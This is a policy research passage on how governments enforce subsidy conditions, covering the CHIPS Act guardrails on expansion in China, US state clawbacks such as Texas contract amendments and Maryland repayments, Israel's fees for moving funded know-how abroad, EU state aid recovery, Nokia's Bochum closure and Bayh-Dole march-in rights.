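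The companies made several of the major decisions about these plants before the awards. TSMC approved an expansion in Nanjing in 2021, and Micron announced in June 2023 that it would invest 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its Xi'an packaging plant. Intel agreed in 2020 to sell its flash-storage business, including the Dalian plant, to SK hynix. The sale closed in March 2025, but the guardrails cannot explain a deal made two years before Congress passed the Act. The sale also changed the plant's owner without adding capacity.

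In October 2024, Intel announced that it would put another $300 million into its Chengdu plant, partly to package and test server chips. The government had chosen Intel for an award that March, but the two sides did not sign until late November. The ten-year restriction began only then, so the announcement itself could not have broken it.

Work on the site after November could be a violation if it added too much capacity, but Intel's baseline may already include the planned capacity. Ordinary packaging generally counts as legacy technology, so Intel could also rely on the looser limit for legacy plants or on the local-market exception. Because the baseline is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether Intel needs any of these defenses.

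The White House was unhappy about the Chinese expansions, but the August 2025 amendment left the guardrails on Intel unchanged. The Chengdu case also shows a weakness in starting the restriction at signing, which gives a company a reason to announce and begin an expansion while it is still negotiating its award.

The effect of the guardrails on advanced plants is very difficult to separate from that of export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC at first had broad permission to keep supplying their existing plants there. In August 2025, Commerce announced that it would withdraw the permissions held by Samsung and SK hynix at the end of the year. It said it intended to license equipment to keep existing plants running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. It later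 replaced the standing permissions with annual approvals for 2026.

A company that wanted to expand an advanced memory plant in China would therefore have needed an export license that Commerce had said it did not intend to grant. If the company did not expand, the guardrails may have made no difference. Export controls are also stricter in one important way, because they may require a license for the faster machines that the guardrails let a company install in an old cleanroom.

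Weak demand could also explain the restraint, at least at first. Memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all cut production. Micron had another reason for caution, because in May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. Weak demand is a less convincing explanation after late 2025, when memory prices rose sharply and extra capacity became more valuable.

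Researchers could most easily detect an effect of the guardrails in activities that the guardrails forbid but export controls allow, such as a large expansion of a plant in China that makes older types of chips, mainly for customers outside the country. They could compare CHIPS recipients with foreign chipmakers that own similar plants in China but took no award. If only the recipients avoided such expansions, the guardrails would be a likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a company with plans to expand in China may have decided not to apply for an award.

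### Who gets enforced against

The Commerce Department took money back from Natcast, which existed to run the center that the award paid for and had no other large business. It paid Intel sooner, with fewer conditions, and received shares in return. It took no known action against the chipmakers with the most to gain from expanding in China.

Intel was also weak in August 2025, so weakness alone does not explain which recipients Commerce enforces against. Intel needed cash, the president had called for its chief executive to resign, and it gave up almost a tenth of its shares. It probably kept its grants because the government wanted its plants. Tan describes Intel as the only company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge logic chips in the United States, whereas Commerce thought it could do Natcast's job itself. On this evidence, a recipient's safety depends more on how hard it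 is to replace than on its size, though two cases are too few to be confident.

The change of administration probably mattered more than anything the recipients did. One administration signed both agreements and the next undid them. A ten-year restriction that began in late 2024 will outlast at least two more presidential elections, so a company considering breaking it in 2031 has to guess how officials not yet in office will respond.

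In 2025, Commerce had easier options than a clawback, since it could withhold $5.7 billion from Intel and declare Natcast's agreement void. It would have neither option against a chipmaker that had a valid agreement and had already received all its money.

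## What surveys and statistics show about state and local clawbacks

American states and cities have spent decades trying to recover subsidies already paid to companies under valid agreements. They give businesses an estimated $70 billion a year, mostly in return for jobs and investment, and most large state programs have some penalty for companies that fall short. Researchers know a good deal about these rules and how often companies miss their targets, but much less about how often those companies have to pay.

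### Penalties on the books

In January 2012, Good Jobs First published *Money Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012), a survey of 238 major subsidy programs in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Together, the programs cost more than $11 billion a year. Mattera and colleagues read each program's statute and regulations, then asked the agency in charge to confirm their reading.

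| Feature | Programs | Share of 238 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report their results | 215 | 90% |
| The agency independently verifies those reports | 148 | 62% |
| There is some penalty for falling short | 178 | 75% |
| The penalties include a clawback | 124 | 52% |
| The penalty is mandatory and has no exceptions | 94 | 39% |
| The agency publishes enforcement totals | 21 | 9% |
| The agency names the companies it has penalized | 14 | 6% |

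Another 41 programs paid companies only after they had performed, so penalties were less necessary. That left 19 with no real recourse against a company that broke its promise. Among the 178 programs with penalties, 53 let officials decide whether to apply them, and 31 had mandatory penalties with exceptions. Some exceptions were very broad. Nine programs excused a company that had made a "good faith effort", and ten allowed for a general economic downturn.

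Mattera and colleagues counted a program as verifying reports only if officials did more than read them, for example by auditing company records or checking job numbers against unemployment insurance data. By that standard, more than a third of the programs had no reliable way to detect a company that overstated its hiring.

The researchers also wanted to measure enforcement, so they asked agencies how often they applied penalties, but many claimed to have no data or refused to share it. Some officials seemed to exaggerate their toughness, while others apparently played it down for fear of hurting their state's "business climate". The researchers therefore gave programs credit for publishing enforcement data, reasoning that an agency willing to publish it probably takes enforcement seriously.

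That theory is reasonable, but a program can score well by that standard and still let many companies avoid penalties. The Texas Enterprise Fund, which the governor's office uses to attract large employers, scored 85 out of 100 for enforcement. It published its totals and named the companies it had penalized, but it had also been quietly changing its contracts for years.

The survey is almost 15 years old, and practice has changed since. Area Development's *Economic Developers Working "Smarter" With Incentives*, a 2013 trade-press article, describes a shift toward paying companies only after they have hired. That shift is far from complete. A columnist complained in Bloomberg Tax's *Louisiana's Tax-Share Problems Prove Clawbacks Must Be Standard* (2025) that states were still approving deals without basic accountability terms.

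### How Texas rewrote its targets

The Texas Enterprise Fund gives cash grants to companies that are choosing between Texas and another state. Its contracts let the state delay payment, cancel the award or reclaim the money with interest. The Texas State Auditor's Office reported in *An Audit Report on The Texas Enterprise Fund* that the fund agreed to pay $506.8 million to 115 projects between September 2003 and August 2013.

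Texas could not have enforced job targets for some of this money. Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Spotlight* (2015) reports that auditors identified 11 projects that were exempt from filing a formal application, creating new direct jobs, or both. These projects received $222.3 million, about 44 percent of the total. The Texas Tribune reported that the auditors also found 36 amendments to 30 awards, which means the state had changed about a quarter of its agreements.

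Two political scientists, Jensen and Thrall, later asked the Texas governor's office for the applications and contracts behind every grant, as they describe in *Who's Afraid of Sunlight?* (2019). Texas law lets companies object to such requests, and companies objected for 45 of the 164 grants. The state still supplied a list of amended contracts, and the researchers obtained 48 of the 56 amendments.

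A few amendments recorded trivial changes, such as a new company name. Most made the company's promise easier to keep, in one of three ways:

- **Fewer jobs.** Lockheed Martin's target fell from 800 to 550, and its grant from $5.48 million to $4 million.
- **More time.** Continental Automotive kept its annual targets but moved each of them back two years.
- **A looser definition of a job.** Comerica, a bank that had promised 200 jobs when it moved its headquarters to Dallas, won permission to count jobs at its subsidiaries. It could also count 15 executives, including its chief executive, if they relocated to Dallas or Houston.

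Companies usually accepted a smaller grant in return for a lower job target. Lockheed's job target fell by 31 percent but its grant fell by only 27 percent, so Texas paid slightly more per job.

A spokesman told The Texas Tribune that the state amended a contract only if the company was in "good standing", meaning that it had met its targets so far or paid the penalties for missing them. A company that expected to miss its next target was therefore still eligible for an amendment until the deadline. Jensen and Thrall found one amendment that lowered a job target the day before the company had to meet it.

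Texas enforced its contracts, but sometimes only after amending them to make them easier to satisfy. Of the 11 companies in the sample that lowered their job targets, nine still paid a clawback, as did eight of the 13 that changed their schedules. The Texas Tribune reported that 15 companies with amended contracts filed compliance reports in 2010, and eight of them missed their new targets too. In all, 61 recipients had paid a clawback by late 2017. Companies returned about $36 million over two years, according to *Promotion of Texas Enterprise Fund focuses on 'clawback' provisions*, a February 2019 article in an Austin newspaper.

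Other states have done the same. Michigan's published amendments include later deadlines, smaller targets and new definitions of a job. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a 2016 audit in New York that found officials had adjusted job targets "after the fact" to match what companies had delivered.

Commerce did something similar with Intel when it kept the completion deadline but changed what "complete" meant. A pause condition would have the same weakness if an agency could privately redefine which training runs the condition covers.

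### How often companies miss their targets

The best estimate of how often companies keep their job promises comes from *When do firms deliver on the jobs they promise in return for state aid?* (Dong, Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024), a study of large public companies. It covers 1,964 subsidies awarded between 2004 and 2015 by 70 programs in 20 states, with data on how many jobs each company promised and whether it reached that number. Companies met 63 percent of the targets.

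The true success rate is probably lower, because the sample includes only programs that disclose results, and the researchers expect companies to perform better when the public can check. The sample covers about 5 percent of the state subsidies that public companies received in those years. Results also varied widely between states, with companies meeting 31 percent of their targets in Kentucky and all of them in Maryland.

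Local journalists have found a similar range. Gannett's reporters calculated that 60 percent of companies that completed job-creation tax credit contracts in Wisconsin over five years hired as many people as they promised. In Minnesota, the *Star Tribune* found that a fifth of subsidized companies missed their commitments between 2004 and 2009.

Dong and colleagues also found that companies with recent labor violations in the same state were about 10 percentage points less likely to meet their targets. Companies that gave money to state politicians were 13 to 15 points less likely, but only if they won the subsidy in a year when the governor was running for reelection. The researchers suggest that governors award some of these subsidies for political reasons, with less regard for whether the jobs will appear.

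Many companies in the study finished just above their targets. They may have hired until they satisfied the contract and then stopped, which would suggest that targets influence them. But the pattern would look much the same if some companies had negotiated targets they already expected to reach.

### Whether clawbacks change what companies do

A company that meets its target may have planned to hire those people anyway. Jensen and Thrall cite a 2018 review by the economist Timothy Bartik, who examined 34 studies and concluded that incentives change between 2 and 25 percent of the location decisions they are meant to influence. On those figures, at least three-quarters of recipients would have come or expanded without the money. Such a company can usually keep its promise at little cost, with or without the threat of repayment.

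*The effect of economic development incentives and clawback provisions on job creation* (Jensen 2017) compared companies in the flagship programs of Maryland and Virginia with similar companies that received nothing. Jensen fixed his methods before he saw the data, so he could not pick the ones that gave a striking result. He found that the programs had essentially no effect on jobs.

Jensen then removed the companies that had faced clawbacks for breaking their agreements. Removing these known failures should have improved the programs' average result, but it did not. The remaining recipients apparently hired no more than similar companies without a subsidy. However, Jensen was testing whether incentives create jobs, so his result cannot show whether companies would have broken their promises more often without clawbacks.

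Other research is more favorable to clawbacks. David Neumark and Diego Grijalva compared job growth across states that introduced hiring tax credits at different times. JLARC's *Findings of peer-reviewed research*, a summary by Virginia's legislative auditors, reports that the credits encouraged hiring during recessions and worked better if the state could recapture them. This is the most direct statistical evidence that clawbacks help. But states that write recapture clauses may also choose recipients more carefully or audit them more often, which could explain the better results.

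Evidence from California avoids part of this problem. The state scores companies that apply for its California Competes credit, and only those above a cutoff advance to the next stage. In *Firm Responses to State Hiring Subsidies*, Hyman, Freedman and colleagues compared applicants just above the cutoff with those just below, which should be very similar. They found that companies expanded in California in response to the credit. The program can recapture credits from companies that break their agreements, but it also has several other safeguards, so the study shows that the whole package worked but doesn't isolate the effect of recapture.

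Disclosure may matter as much as penalties. De Simone, Lester and Raghunandan studied 48,243 state and local subsidies in 27 states, awarded between 2008 and 2015 and worth about $330,000 on average. Most were small tax breaks and grants that attract little press coverage. The study found more job growth from subsidies where the law required internal disclosure than where it did not, according to Texas McCombs' *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone's Watching*. In 2020, Slattery and Zidar studied much larger deals by comparing the places that won them with the runners-up. They found some direct job gains but no strong evidence of wider economic growth.

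A funder would need to see a comparison of similar companies that made the same promise, some with a clawback and some without. None of these studies makes that comparison, and apparently no other published study does either.

### Companies that expect to comply

Even if companies with clawbacks did keep more of their promises, the reason might only be that companies likely to keep their promises are more willing to accept clawbacks. A company confident of hiring 500 people risks little by agreeing to one, while a company that doubts its own forecast may ask for different terms or build in another state.

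Suppose 100 companies want subsidies. Sixty are confident, and 90 percent of them will meet their targets. The other 40 are doubtful, and only 30 percent of them will. If the state has no clawback, all 100 sign and 66 meet their targets. If it introduces one, all the confident companies still sign, but 30 of the doubtful ones go elsewhere. Of the 70 that sign, 57 meet their targets. The success rate rises from 66 to 81 percent, even though the clawback has not changed what any company does after signing.

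This result might suit a state, because it has avoided paying 30 companies, most of which would have failed. It is much less useful to a funder that wants to restrain the companies most likely to break a promise, because those companies declined the money.

Companies can also drop out of a subsidy agreement later to avoid its conditions. UT News' *The Bait and Switch of Austin's Economic Development* (2019) reports that Dropbox, eBay and Facebook dropped out of their agreements with the city of Austin, which publishes its contracts. They still sought millions of dollars from the Texas Enterprise Fund, which at the time did not publish its contracts or have the jobs independently verified. A study that counted only the companies that stayed in the city's program would have overstated how effective Austin's conditions were.

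The bias can also make clawbacks look useless even if they help, because an agency may insist on them only for companies it distrusts. A researcher could separate the effect of clawbacks from this bias by studying a state that suddenly imposed them on every recipient, and comparing companies that applied just before the change with those that applied just after.

### Lordstown and Foxconn

General Motors received more than $60 million in Ohio tax credits after promising in 2009 to keep its Lordstown car plant running well into the 2020s. It ended production there in March 2019. In September 2020, the state's Tax Credit Authority ordered it to repay $28 million, less than half of what it had received, and to spend another $12 million on projects in the surrounding region.

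Ohio may have been able to demand more. *Outfoxed or Conning Ourselves?* (Smathers 2019) compared the subsidy rules of three midwestern states and argued that Ohio's statute might allow it to recapture an incentive in full. By the time of the order, though, GM and a partner were building a battery factory near the old plant, so officials had a reason to stay on good terms with a company bringing jobs to the same valley.

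The clawback did not keep the plant open either. Demand for the small car it made had fallen, and even repaying the full $60 million would have cost far less than running an underused factory for another decade.

Wisconsin's 2017 contract with Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, instead granted state tax credits only after the state had confirmed each year's hiring and investment. Foxconn could earn up to $2.85 billion in credits if it invested $10 billion in a display factory and hired 13,000 people. Foxconn missed the minimum number of jobs in the first year, and the state later refused it credits for the second year as well.

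In April 2021, Wisconsin and Foxconn signed a much smaller contract, under which Foxconn could earn up to $80 million for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment. The job target fell by 89 percent and the maximum subsidy by 97 percent, so the most the state could pay per promised job dropped from about $219,000 to $55,000. When Texas renegotiated with Lockheed, its cost per job rose. The two deals differ in many ways, but Wisconsin had a clear advantage because it had not yet paid Foxconn any of the credits, so it had no money to recover.

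Local governments near the Foxconn site were more exposed because they had already spent heavily on land, roads and water lines. Making payment depend on performance could not protect money they had already spent, so they had to rely on taxes that Foxconn had guaranteed to pay in later years.

### What a breach costs

Nobody appears to have measured the share of breaches that leads to repayment across the states. That share is needed to estimate *c*, the term in the compliance inequality for the chance of recovering money already paid. The available evidence consists of individual cases in which the sums are known.

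| Company | Received | Repaid or ordered to repay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair Broadcasting, Maryland | $1.3 million | $1.47 million | All, with interest |
| Dell, North Carolina | About $33.5 million | About $27.5 million | 82% |
| Under Armour, Maryland | $2 million | $1.38 million | 69% |
| General Motors, Ohio | Over $60 million | $28 million | Under 47% |
| Evergreen Solar, Massachusetts | $21 million | $3 million | 14% |

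These cases are not a fair sample, because companies that never had to repay anything rarely make the news, but they suggest why recoveries vary so much. Dell closed its computer plant in Winston-Salem five years after state and local officials assembled a package worth up to $280 million. Mattera and colleagues report that Dell repaid $26 million in local subsidies and a $1.5 million state grant, but refused to return about $6 million in state tax credits. (The table assumes Dell received no other benefits.) Dell could afford to pay, so the outcome depended on the wording of each subsidy.

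Evergreen could not compete with cheaper Chinese solar panels, and Massachusetts expected to recover very little of its direct grants. Rhode Island also had trouble recovering money from a video game company founded by the baseball player Curt Schilling. The company had promised 450 jobs but went bankrupt within two years, and The American Prospect reported that the state had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors.

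Maryland's record is the most orderly. The Maryland Department of Commerce's *Clawbacks* (2026) lists 11 entries with the size of each award, the amount recaptured and the reason. Under Armour owed $1,376,000 because it fell 344 jobs short, at $4,000 per job. One small firm repaid $6,719 because it was three jobs short. The state collected about $3.3 million across ten entries, three-quarters of it from two companies. It waived the eleventh, a $12,311 claim against Choice Hotels, on condition that the company complete a new expansion agreement.

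Formulas like this one leave little to argue about, which probably makes officials more willing to apply them. But the list includes only the cases in which Maryland found a shortfall and acted on it. It does not show how many breaches officials missed or let pass, so it cannot be used to calculate the missing share.

Texas shows that even a complete official record could mislead, because a company that lowers its target the day before the deadline has technically kept its promise. To calculate the share of breaches that led to repayment, a researcher would have to compare each company's performance with its original contract, which the public often cannot see.

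Discretion makes these private changes possible. It can be used legitimately, since an agency may do better by accepting 550 jobs than by bankrupting a company that promised 800. The danger is that officials, like the company, want to avoid a public failure. Governors announce subsidized plants in press releases and attend the ribbon-cuttings, and voters learn from a clawback that the deal went wrong. In January 2010, the governor of Texas announced that he would amend 11 contracts. His critics told The Austin Chronicle (2010) that he was trying to reduce the impact of their forthcoming report on the fund.

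Publicity also affects companies' behavior. Jensen and Thrall found that companies with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percentage points more likely to challenge the request for their records. Companies that had already paid a clawback, which the state publishes, were 12 to 15 points less likely to do so, although this second result weakened after controlling for the size of the investment. They reason that a company already exposed for breaking its promise has little left to hide. Some companies even accepted smaller grants to avoid a public clawback, which suggests that they feared the embarrassment as well as the repayment.

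There may be a financial reason for this. Dong and colleagues found that companies that met their targets were more likely to win further subsidies over the next four years, especially in the same state. The effect appeared only in the third and fourth years, when officials were more likely to know whether the targets had been met. A company that expects to seek more subsidies could therefore lose future awards as well as the current one if it misses its targets. This incentive depends on other funders being able to see whether the company met its original targets, so private amendments remove it.

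An official whose region relies on one large employer has good reason to avoid a dispute with it, as Ohio did when it settled with GM for less than half the amount at issue. Greg LeRoy, who founded Good Jobs First, says there is no evidence that clawbacks harm a state's business climate, and points out that New York City recaptured $24.7 million from Pfizer in 2010 after the company moved jobs elsewhere. But his organization campaigns for clawbacks, and New York can do without Pfizer more easily than a small town can do without its only factory. Jensen and Thrall recommend giving enforcement to an independent body and setting clear rules for amendments. An independent body would take the decision away from the officials who announced the deal, but the region would still depend on the same employer.

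## How other subsidy schemes restrict technology transfer and relocation

Like the CHIPS guardrails, several other subsidy schemes limit what a company may do after it accepts public money. In the European Union, an independent body can order a government to take back a subsidy, even against the wishes of the officials who paid it. Israel leaves enforcement to the agency that gave the grant, but charges companies for taking funded technology abroad. In the United States, research agencies can end a company's exclusive control of an invention the agency funded. The Israeli and American laws are more than 40 years old, so there has been far more time for cases to arise under them than under the CHIPS guardrails.

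### Israel's price for leaving

The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, pays part of the cost of companies' research and development. A start-up repays its grant only if the funded project earns revenue. It then pays the Authority 3 to 5 percent of that revenue each year until it has repaid the grant with interest.

Israel restricts the transfer of subsidized know-how abroad under *The Encouragement of Research, Development and Technological Innovation in the Industry Law* (Israel Innovation Authority translation, 2025). The law requires the Authority's council to give high priority to keeping this know-how in Israeli hands, but lets the council allow transfers abroad and set the terms. A company that wants to sell the know-how to a foreign buyer needs approval from one of the Authority's research committees and usually has to pay.

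In its guide for investors, the Israel Innovation Authority explains that the payment depends on the grant, the sale price and the company's research spending, minus any royalties already paid. When a company licenses know-how abroad instead of selling it, the Authority takes a share of the revenue equal to the grant divided by the related research spending. If a sale uses the same share, the formula is

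**payment = sale price × (grants ÷ research spending) − royalties already paid**

The payment must be at least the grants plus interest, minus royalties. It cannot exceed six times the grants plus interest, or three times if the buyer commits to keeping the company's research jobs in Israel for at least three years.

Suppose a company has spent $10 million on research, $2 million of it from grants, and has paid no royalties. The Authority's share is 20 percent. Leaving out interest, the company would owe the following.

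| Sale price | 20 percent share | Payment | Payment if the research jobs stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million | $2 million (the minimum) | $2 million |
| $30 million | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| $50 million | $10 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | $12 million (the cap) | $6 million |

Unlike an ordinary clawback, the Israeli scheme can therefore collect several times what the funder gave. Companies accept these terms, perhaps because a young company with no revenue has few other sources of money and the largest payments are due only if the company is sold for a high price.

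Few companies pay close to the cap. According to the Authority, the median payment by start-ups for moving know-how abroad between 2005 and 2024 was less than 1.5 times the grant. Companies do pay, then, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate because there is no count of how many paid or how many moved know-how without asking.

Under the statute, anyone who transfers funded know-how abroad without the approval the grant program requires can go to prison for three years. The Authority can also cancel a company's approval, demand the grant money back and hold up its other grants. The company then has 90 days to repay with interest, and the state can collect the debt as if it were a tax. If the company obtained the grant through false statements, interest runs from the day it received the money.

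Foreign buyers probably do much of the Authority's monitoring, because a buyer that pays $50 million for technology will want to know that the seller had the right to sell it. The statute supports this by requiring companies to report a change of control and foreign parties that acquire a significant direct stake to sign an undertaking. The fine for failing to report a change of control is only 6,000 shekels, although the Authority also publishes the names of companies it fines.

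### Moving production, and the reforms that followed

Companies also need approval to move production out of Israel. However, Goldfarb's *Revisions to the Israeli Innovation Authority Rules*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that a company moving less than 10 percent of its manufacturing capacity only has to notify the Authority, which has 30 days to refuse. A company that moves a larger share generally pays royalties at a faster rate and up to a higher total.

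According to Herzog, another law firm, that total rises in steps for grants that companies applied for before 25 October 2023. A company owes up to 120 percent of its grant, plus interest, if it makes less than half of the product abroad, up to 150 percent if it makes between 50 and 90 percent abroad, and up to 300 percent if it makes more than that. A company with a $2 million grant would owe up to $3 million, before interest, if it moved 60 percent of production, and up to $6 million if it moved all of it. An Israeli company that has moved some of its production therefore still has a reason not to move more, unlike a chipmaker that has exceeded its CHIPS limit.

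The restrictions continue even after a company repays the grant in full, according to vLex's *Overview Of Israel's R&D Law And Funding*.

Most of the later reforms made it easier to use funded know-how abroad. The Authority originally could not approve foreign licenses, according to FBC, an Israeli law firm. A company that wanted to license its technology abroad had to apply as if selling it outright, and could owe up to six times its grant. The Authority can now approve a license and take a share of the income as it arrives. A multinational can also license know-how within its own group for 5 percent of the funded company's license revenue, up to 1.5 times the grant plus interest. But Tepper, a lawyer at FBC, warns clients that the Authority may charge the full exit fee if the multinational departs from its business plan. Mondaq's *The Israel Innovation Authority Issues New Directives Regarding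 Royalty Payments* reports that the Authority also cut the annual royalty rate for smaller companies from 3.5 to 3 percent.

These changes suggest that a very high price can discourage activity the government would welcome, such as a license that brings income to an Israeli company while its researchers stay where they are. Israel made the changes through general rules, whereas Texas and the US Commerce Department loosened conditions one company at a time. The Israeli Authority must publish its program rules so that the public can track changes. The council can normally make transfers abroad easier only if at least two of its three public members attend and agree.

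### European duties to stay, and orders to repay

A subsidy in one EU country can harm competitors in another, so EU governments may support companies only under common rules, which the European Commission enforces. A company that receives regional investment aid must generally keep the investment in the region for five years after completing it, or three years if the company is small or medium-sized. It must also confirm that it has not moved the same activity to the subsidized site from another country in the European Economic Area in the two years before it applied, and promise not to do so until two years after the investment is complete.

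The bar on relocation followed complaints that European money was paying companies to move jobs around Europe. In 2005, critics accused the EU of funding the appliance maker AEG's move from Germany to Poland. The EU then issued guidelines against subsidizing such moves, according to *Subsidy Sharks?* (2008), a report by the German public broadcaster DW.

The Commission's strongest power concerns aid that a government should not have given. Aid is "unlawful" if the government paid it without the Commission's prior approval, and "incompatible" if it breaks the rules on what governments may support. If aid is both, the Commission must order the government to recover it with compound interest. Before a 1999 regulation, the Commission could choose whether to order recovery. Derenne (2021), in a presentation for lawyers, stresses that recovery is "not a sanction", because it only restores the position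 before the payment. The only exceptions are cases outside the time limit and orders that would breach a general principle of law. A government can defend its failure to recover the money only by showing that recovery was absolutely impossible.

State aid is recovered because the government broke the rules, so the company may have kept every promise it made. Recovery is therefore poor evidence on whether clawbacks change companies' behavior, but better evidence on whether governments can get back money they have already paid, including from companies they wanted to help.

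European governments can recover unlawful aid, but often slowly. European Sources Online gives Commission figures showing that governments recovered €530 million in 2010 and €10.9 billion over ten years. Within two years, 57 percent of unlawful aid had either been recovered or been taken to court by the Commission, compared with 26.9 percent in 2007. This measure overstates recovery because it includes lawsuits, and most of the improvement was in new cases while a backlog of old ones remained. The duty to order recovery was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the improvement.

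A government that does not want to recover aid can cause long delays. The Commission ordered Bulgaria to recover aid it had given through swaps of forest land. According to Chambers' *Bulgaria's Forest Land Swaps*, the Commission found that an expert valuing the land was not independent and asked for new valuations. Landowners challenged the recovery in Bulgarian courts, and the Commission eventually sued Bulgaria, complaining that it had recovered only a very small part of the aid. Bulgaria argued that the delay was not its fault, but Lexxion's *Judicial Challenges to Recovery of Incompatible State Aid* explains that such court challenges do not make recovery absolutely impossible.

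Auditors have found similar delays in recovering misspent money from the EU's own budget, which is a separate system. The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission's systems for recovering irregular EU expenditure* (2024) argued that the Commission could recover more money, and faster. Officials typically took 14 to 23 months after a funded activity ended to request repayment, and another three to five months to get the money, according to The Brussels Times' *Auditors tell the EU and Member States to speed up the recovery*. They waived between 1 and 8 percent of the money owed, when debtors were insolvent or collection would have cost more than it brought in. The auditors accepted these reasons but warned that the long wait made recovery less likely.

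Enforcement has been slower still for regional development money. The Commission can cut a member state's funding if it finds irregular spending, but it did not make its first such decision for the 2014–2020 funding period until September 2025. Funding for that period totaled €404.8 billion, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors points out flaws in financial corrections system* (2025). In May 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate the lack of harmonization among European clawback rules, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament of 8 May 2025 on competition policy*.

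### Nokia leaves Bochum

In January 2008, Nokia announced that it would close its mobile phone plant in Bochum, in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, and move production to Hungary and Romania. The plant had 2,300 permanent workers and about 1,000 temporary ones. The state had given Nokia about €41 million to support the plant in 1998 and 1999, and the state premier promised to get the money back.

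The duty to stay could not help him because it had run out in September 2006, as Christa Thoben, a minister in the state government, acknowledged. She added that Nokia decided about six months later to build its Romanian plant. The timing suggests that the duty may have kept Nokia in Bochum until it expired, though Nokia could also have waited for other reasons.

The state based its demand on jobs instead. Nokia had agreed to employ 2,860 full staff members, and the state claimed that it fell 200 to 400 short between 2002 and 2005, according to DW's *Subsidy Fraud?* (2008). Nokia replied that it had invested more than the agreement required and that its temporary workers made up the difference. IISD's *Nokia and North Rhine-Westphalia spar over investment subsidies* reports that the target was originally 3,459 jobs, but an earlier state government lowered it when Nokia missed it. Nokia also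 said that it had sent the state details of the jobs it created and had received no complaints. If that is true, officials did not object to the shortfall until the company decided to leave.

In March 2008, the state demanded that Nokia repay the full €41 million plus about €19 million in interest, according to DW's *Phone Bill Due* (2008). This was harsh for a shortfall of 350 jobs, for which proportional repayment would have been about €5 million before interest. Eurofound's *Social plan for redundant workers agreed at Nokia plant in Bochum* (2008) reports that Nokia let the deadline pass while talks continued.

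The two sides settled that summer without Nokia directly repaying the subsidy. Nokia agreed to put €20 million, plus the net proceeds from selling the site, into a program called "Growth for Bochum". The state added €20 million, and both sides declared the subsidy question closed. The Local cites a German magazine's report that the state dropped its demand for repayment in return for the fund.

By June 2009, the program had about €53 million for some 30 projects, according to the press release *Nokia, the Federal State of North Rhine-Westphalia and the City of Bochum* (2009). If the two contributions of €20 million were part of that total, the site sale supplied about €13 million. Nokia would then have given up about €33 million, a little over half of what the state had demanded. The region got new investment, but the state's budget was €20 million worse off.

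In a separate dispute, Nokia repaid about €1.3 million of a €4 million federal research grant, plus interest. According to DW's *Phone Row* (2008), the research ministry held that Germany should have benefited from the results, which would no longer happen after the closure. This smaller dispute is closer to the Israeli scheme because it concerned where a company used publicly funded research.

The repayment was probably too small to keep Nokia's Bochum plant open. IISD gives hourly labor costs of about €29 in Bochum and €7 in Romania. If 2,300 workers each worked 1,700 hours a year, the same hours would cost about €86 million less in Romania, so even a €60 million repayment would have been less than a year's savings. Nokia also agreed to spend €200 million on severance and support for its workers, more than three times what the state wanted back.

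### Patents that the government can open up

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the agency that paid for the research keeps "march-in rights". It can require the patent holder to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms, and can grant the license itself if the holder refuses. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) gives four grounds for marching in:

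- the holder has not taken effective steps to bring the invention into practical use, and is not expected to do so within a reasonable time
- the holder is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need
- the holder is not meeting federal requirements for public use
- the holder did not obtain a required promise to manufacture in the United States, or a licensee broke that promise

The last ground is a restriction on location, much like Israel's rules on production. When an agency marches in, the patent holder loses its exclusive control, which for a successful drug could be worth many times the original grant. The agency does not take any money back.

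By February 2026, agencies had received about a dozen petitions to march in and had refused them all, and no agency had marched in on its own initiative. Most petitions asked the Department of Health and Human Services to lower the price of a drug or other medical technology. The Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* had earlier counted six petitions to the National Institutes of Health, which denied each one.

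Several of the petitions concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost $178,000 a year without insurance. University of California researchers had developed it partly with federal grants. In March 2023, the health department refused to march in because the drug was widely available. It also doubted that marching in would lower the price, because the proceedings would take a long time and the patents might have little time left.

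The refusals also reflect a dispute about what "reasonable terms" means. Under the law, an invention is in practical use only if its benefits are available to the public on such terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* explains that some groups consider a very high price unreasonable, while others think it is enough that people can buy the product. No court has settled the question, because no agency has ever used the power.

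In December 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed guidance that would let agencies consider price. About 91 percent of the 51,762 public comments supported it, but every university that commented opposed it. Opponents feared that companies would stop investing in federally funded inventions if the government might later open them to competitors. By December 2025, the institute had no timetable for finishing the guidance because the agencies could not agree.

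Before an agency can act, it must show that its money led to the invention. GAO notes that some patents do not disclose federal support, or disclose it incorrectly. In August 2025, the Commerce Department wrote to Harvard University about its compliance with the Bayh-Dole Act, but *March-In Rights Revisited*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, found no sign that a funding agency had begun march-in proceedings.

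March-in rights may still have some effect. Several people told GAO that the threat of using them gives agencies leverage to get inventions onto the market. This is plausible for a university with an unused patent, which would give up little by complying. A drug company has less reason to worry, because agencies have refused every petition about prices.

### What goes with enforcement

| Scheme | What the recipient can lose | Who decides | Discretion | Record |
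|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, know-how sold abroad | Up to six times the grant, plus interest | The funder | Some, within a formula | Median start-up payment under 1.5 times the grant |
| EU, unlawful State aid | The aid plus interest | The Commission | Almost none | €10.9 billion recovered in the ten years to 2010 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, Nokia's subsidy | The subsidy plus interest | The funder | Wide | €60 million demanded, then a regional fund |
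| US, march-in rights | Exclusive control of a patent | The funder | Wide | About a dozen petitions, none granted |

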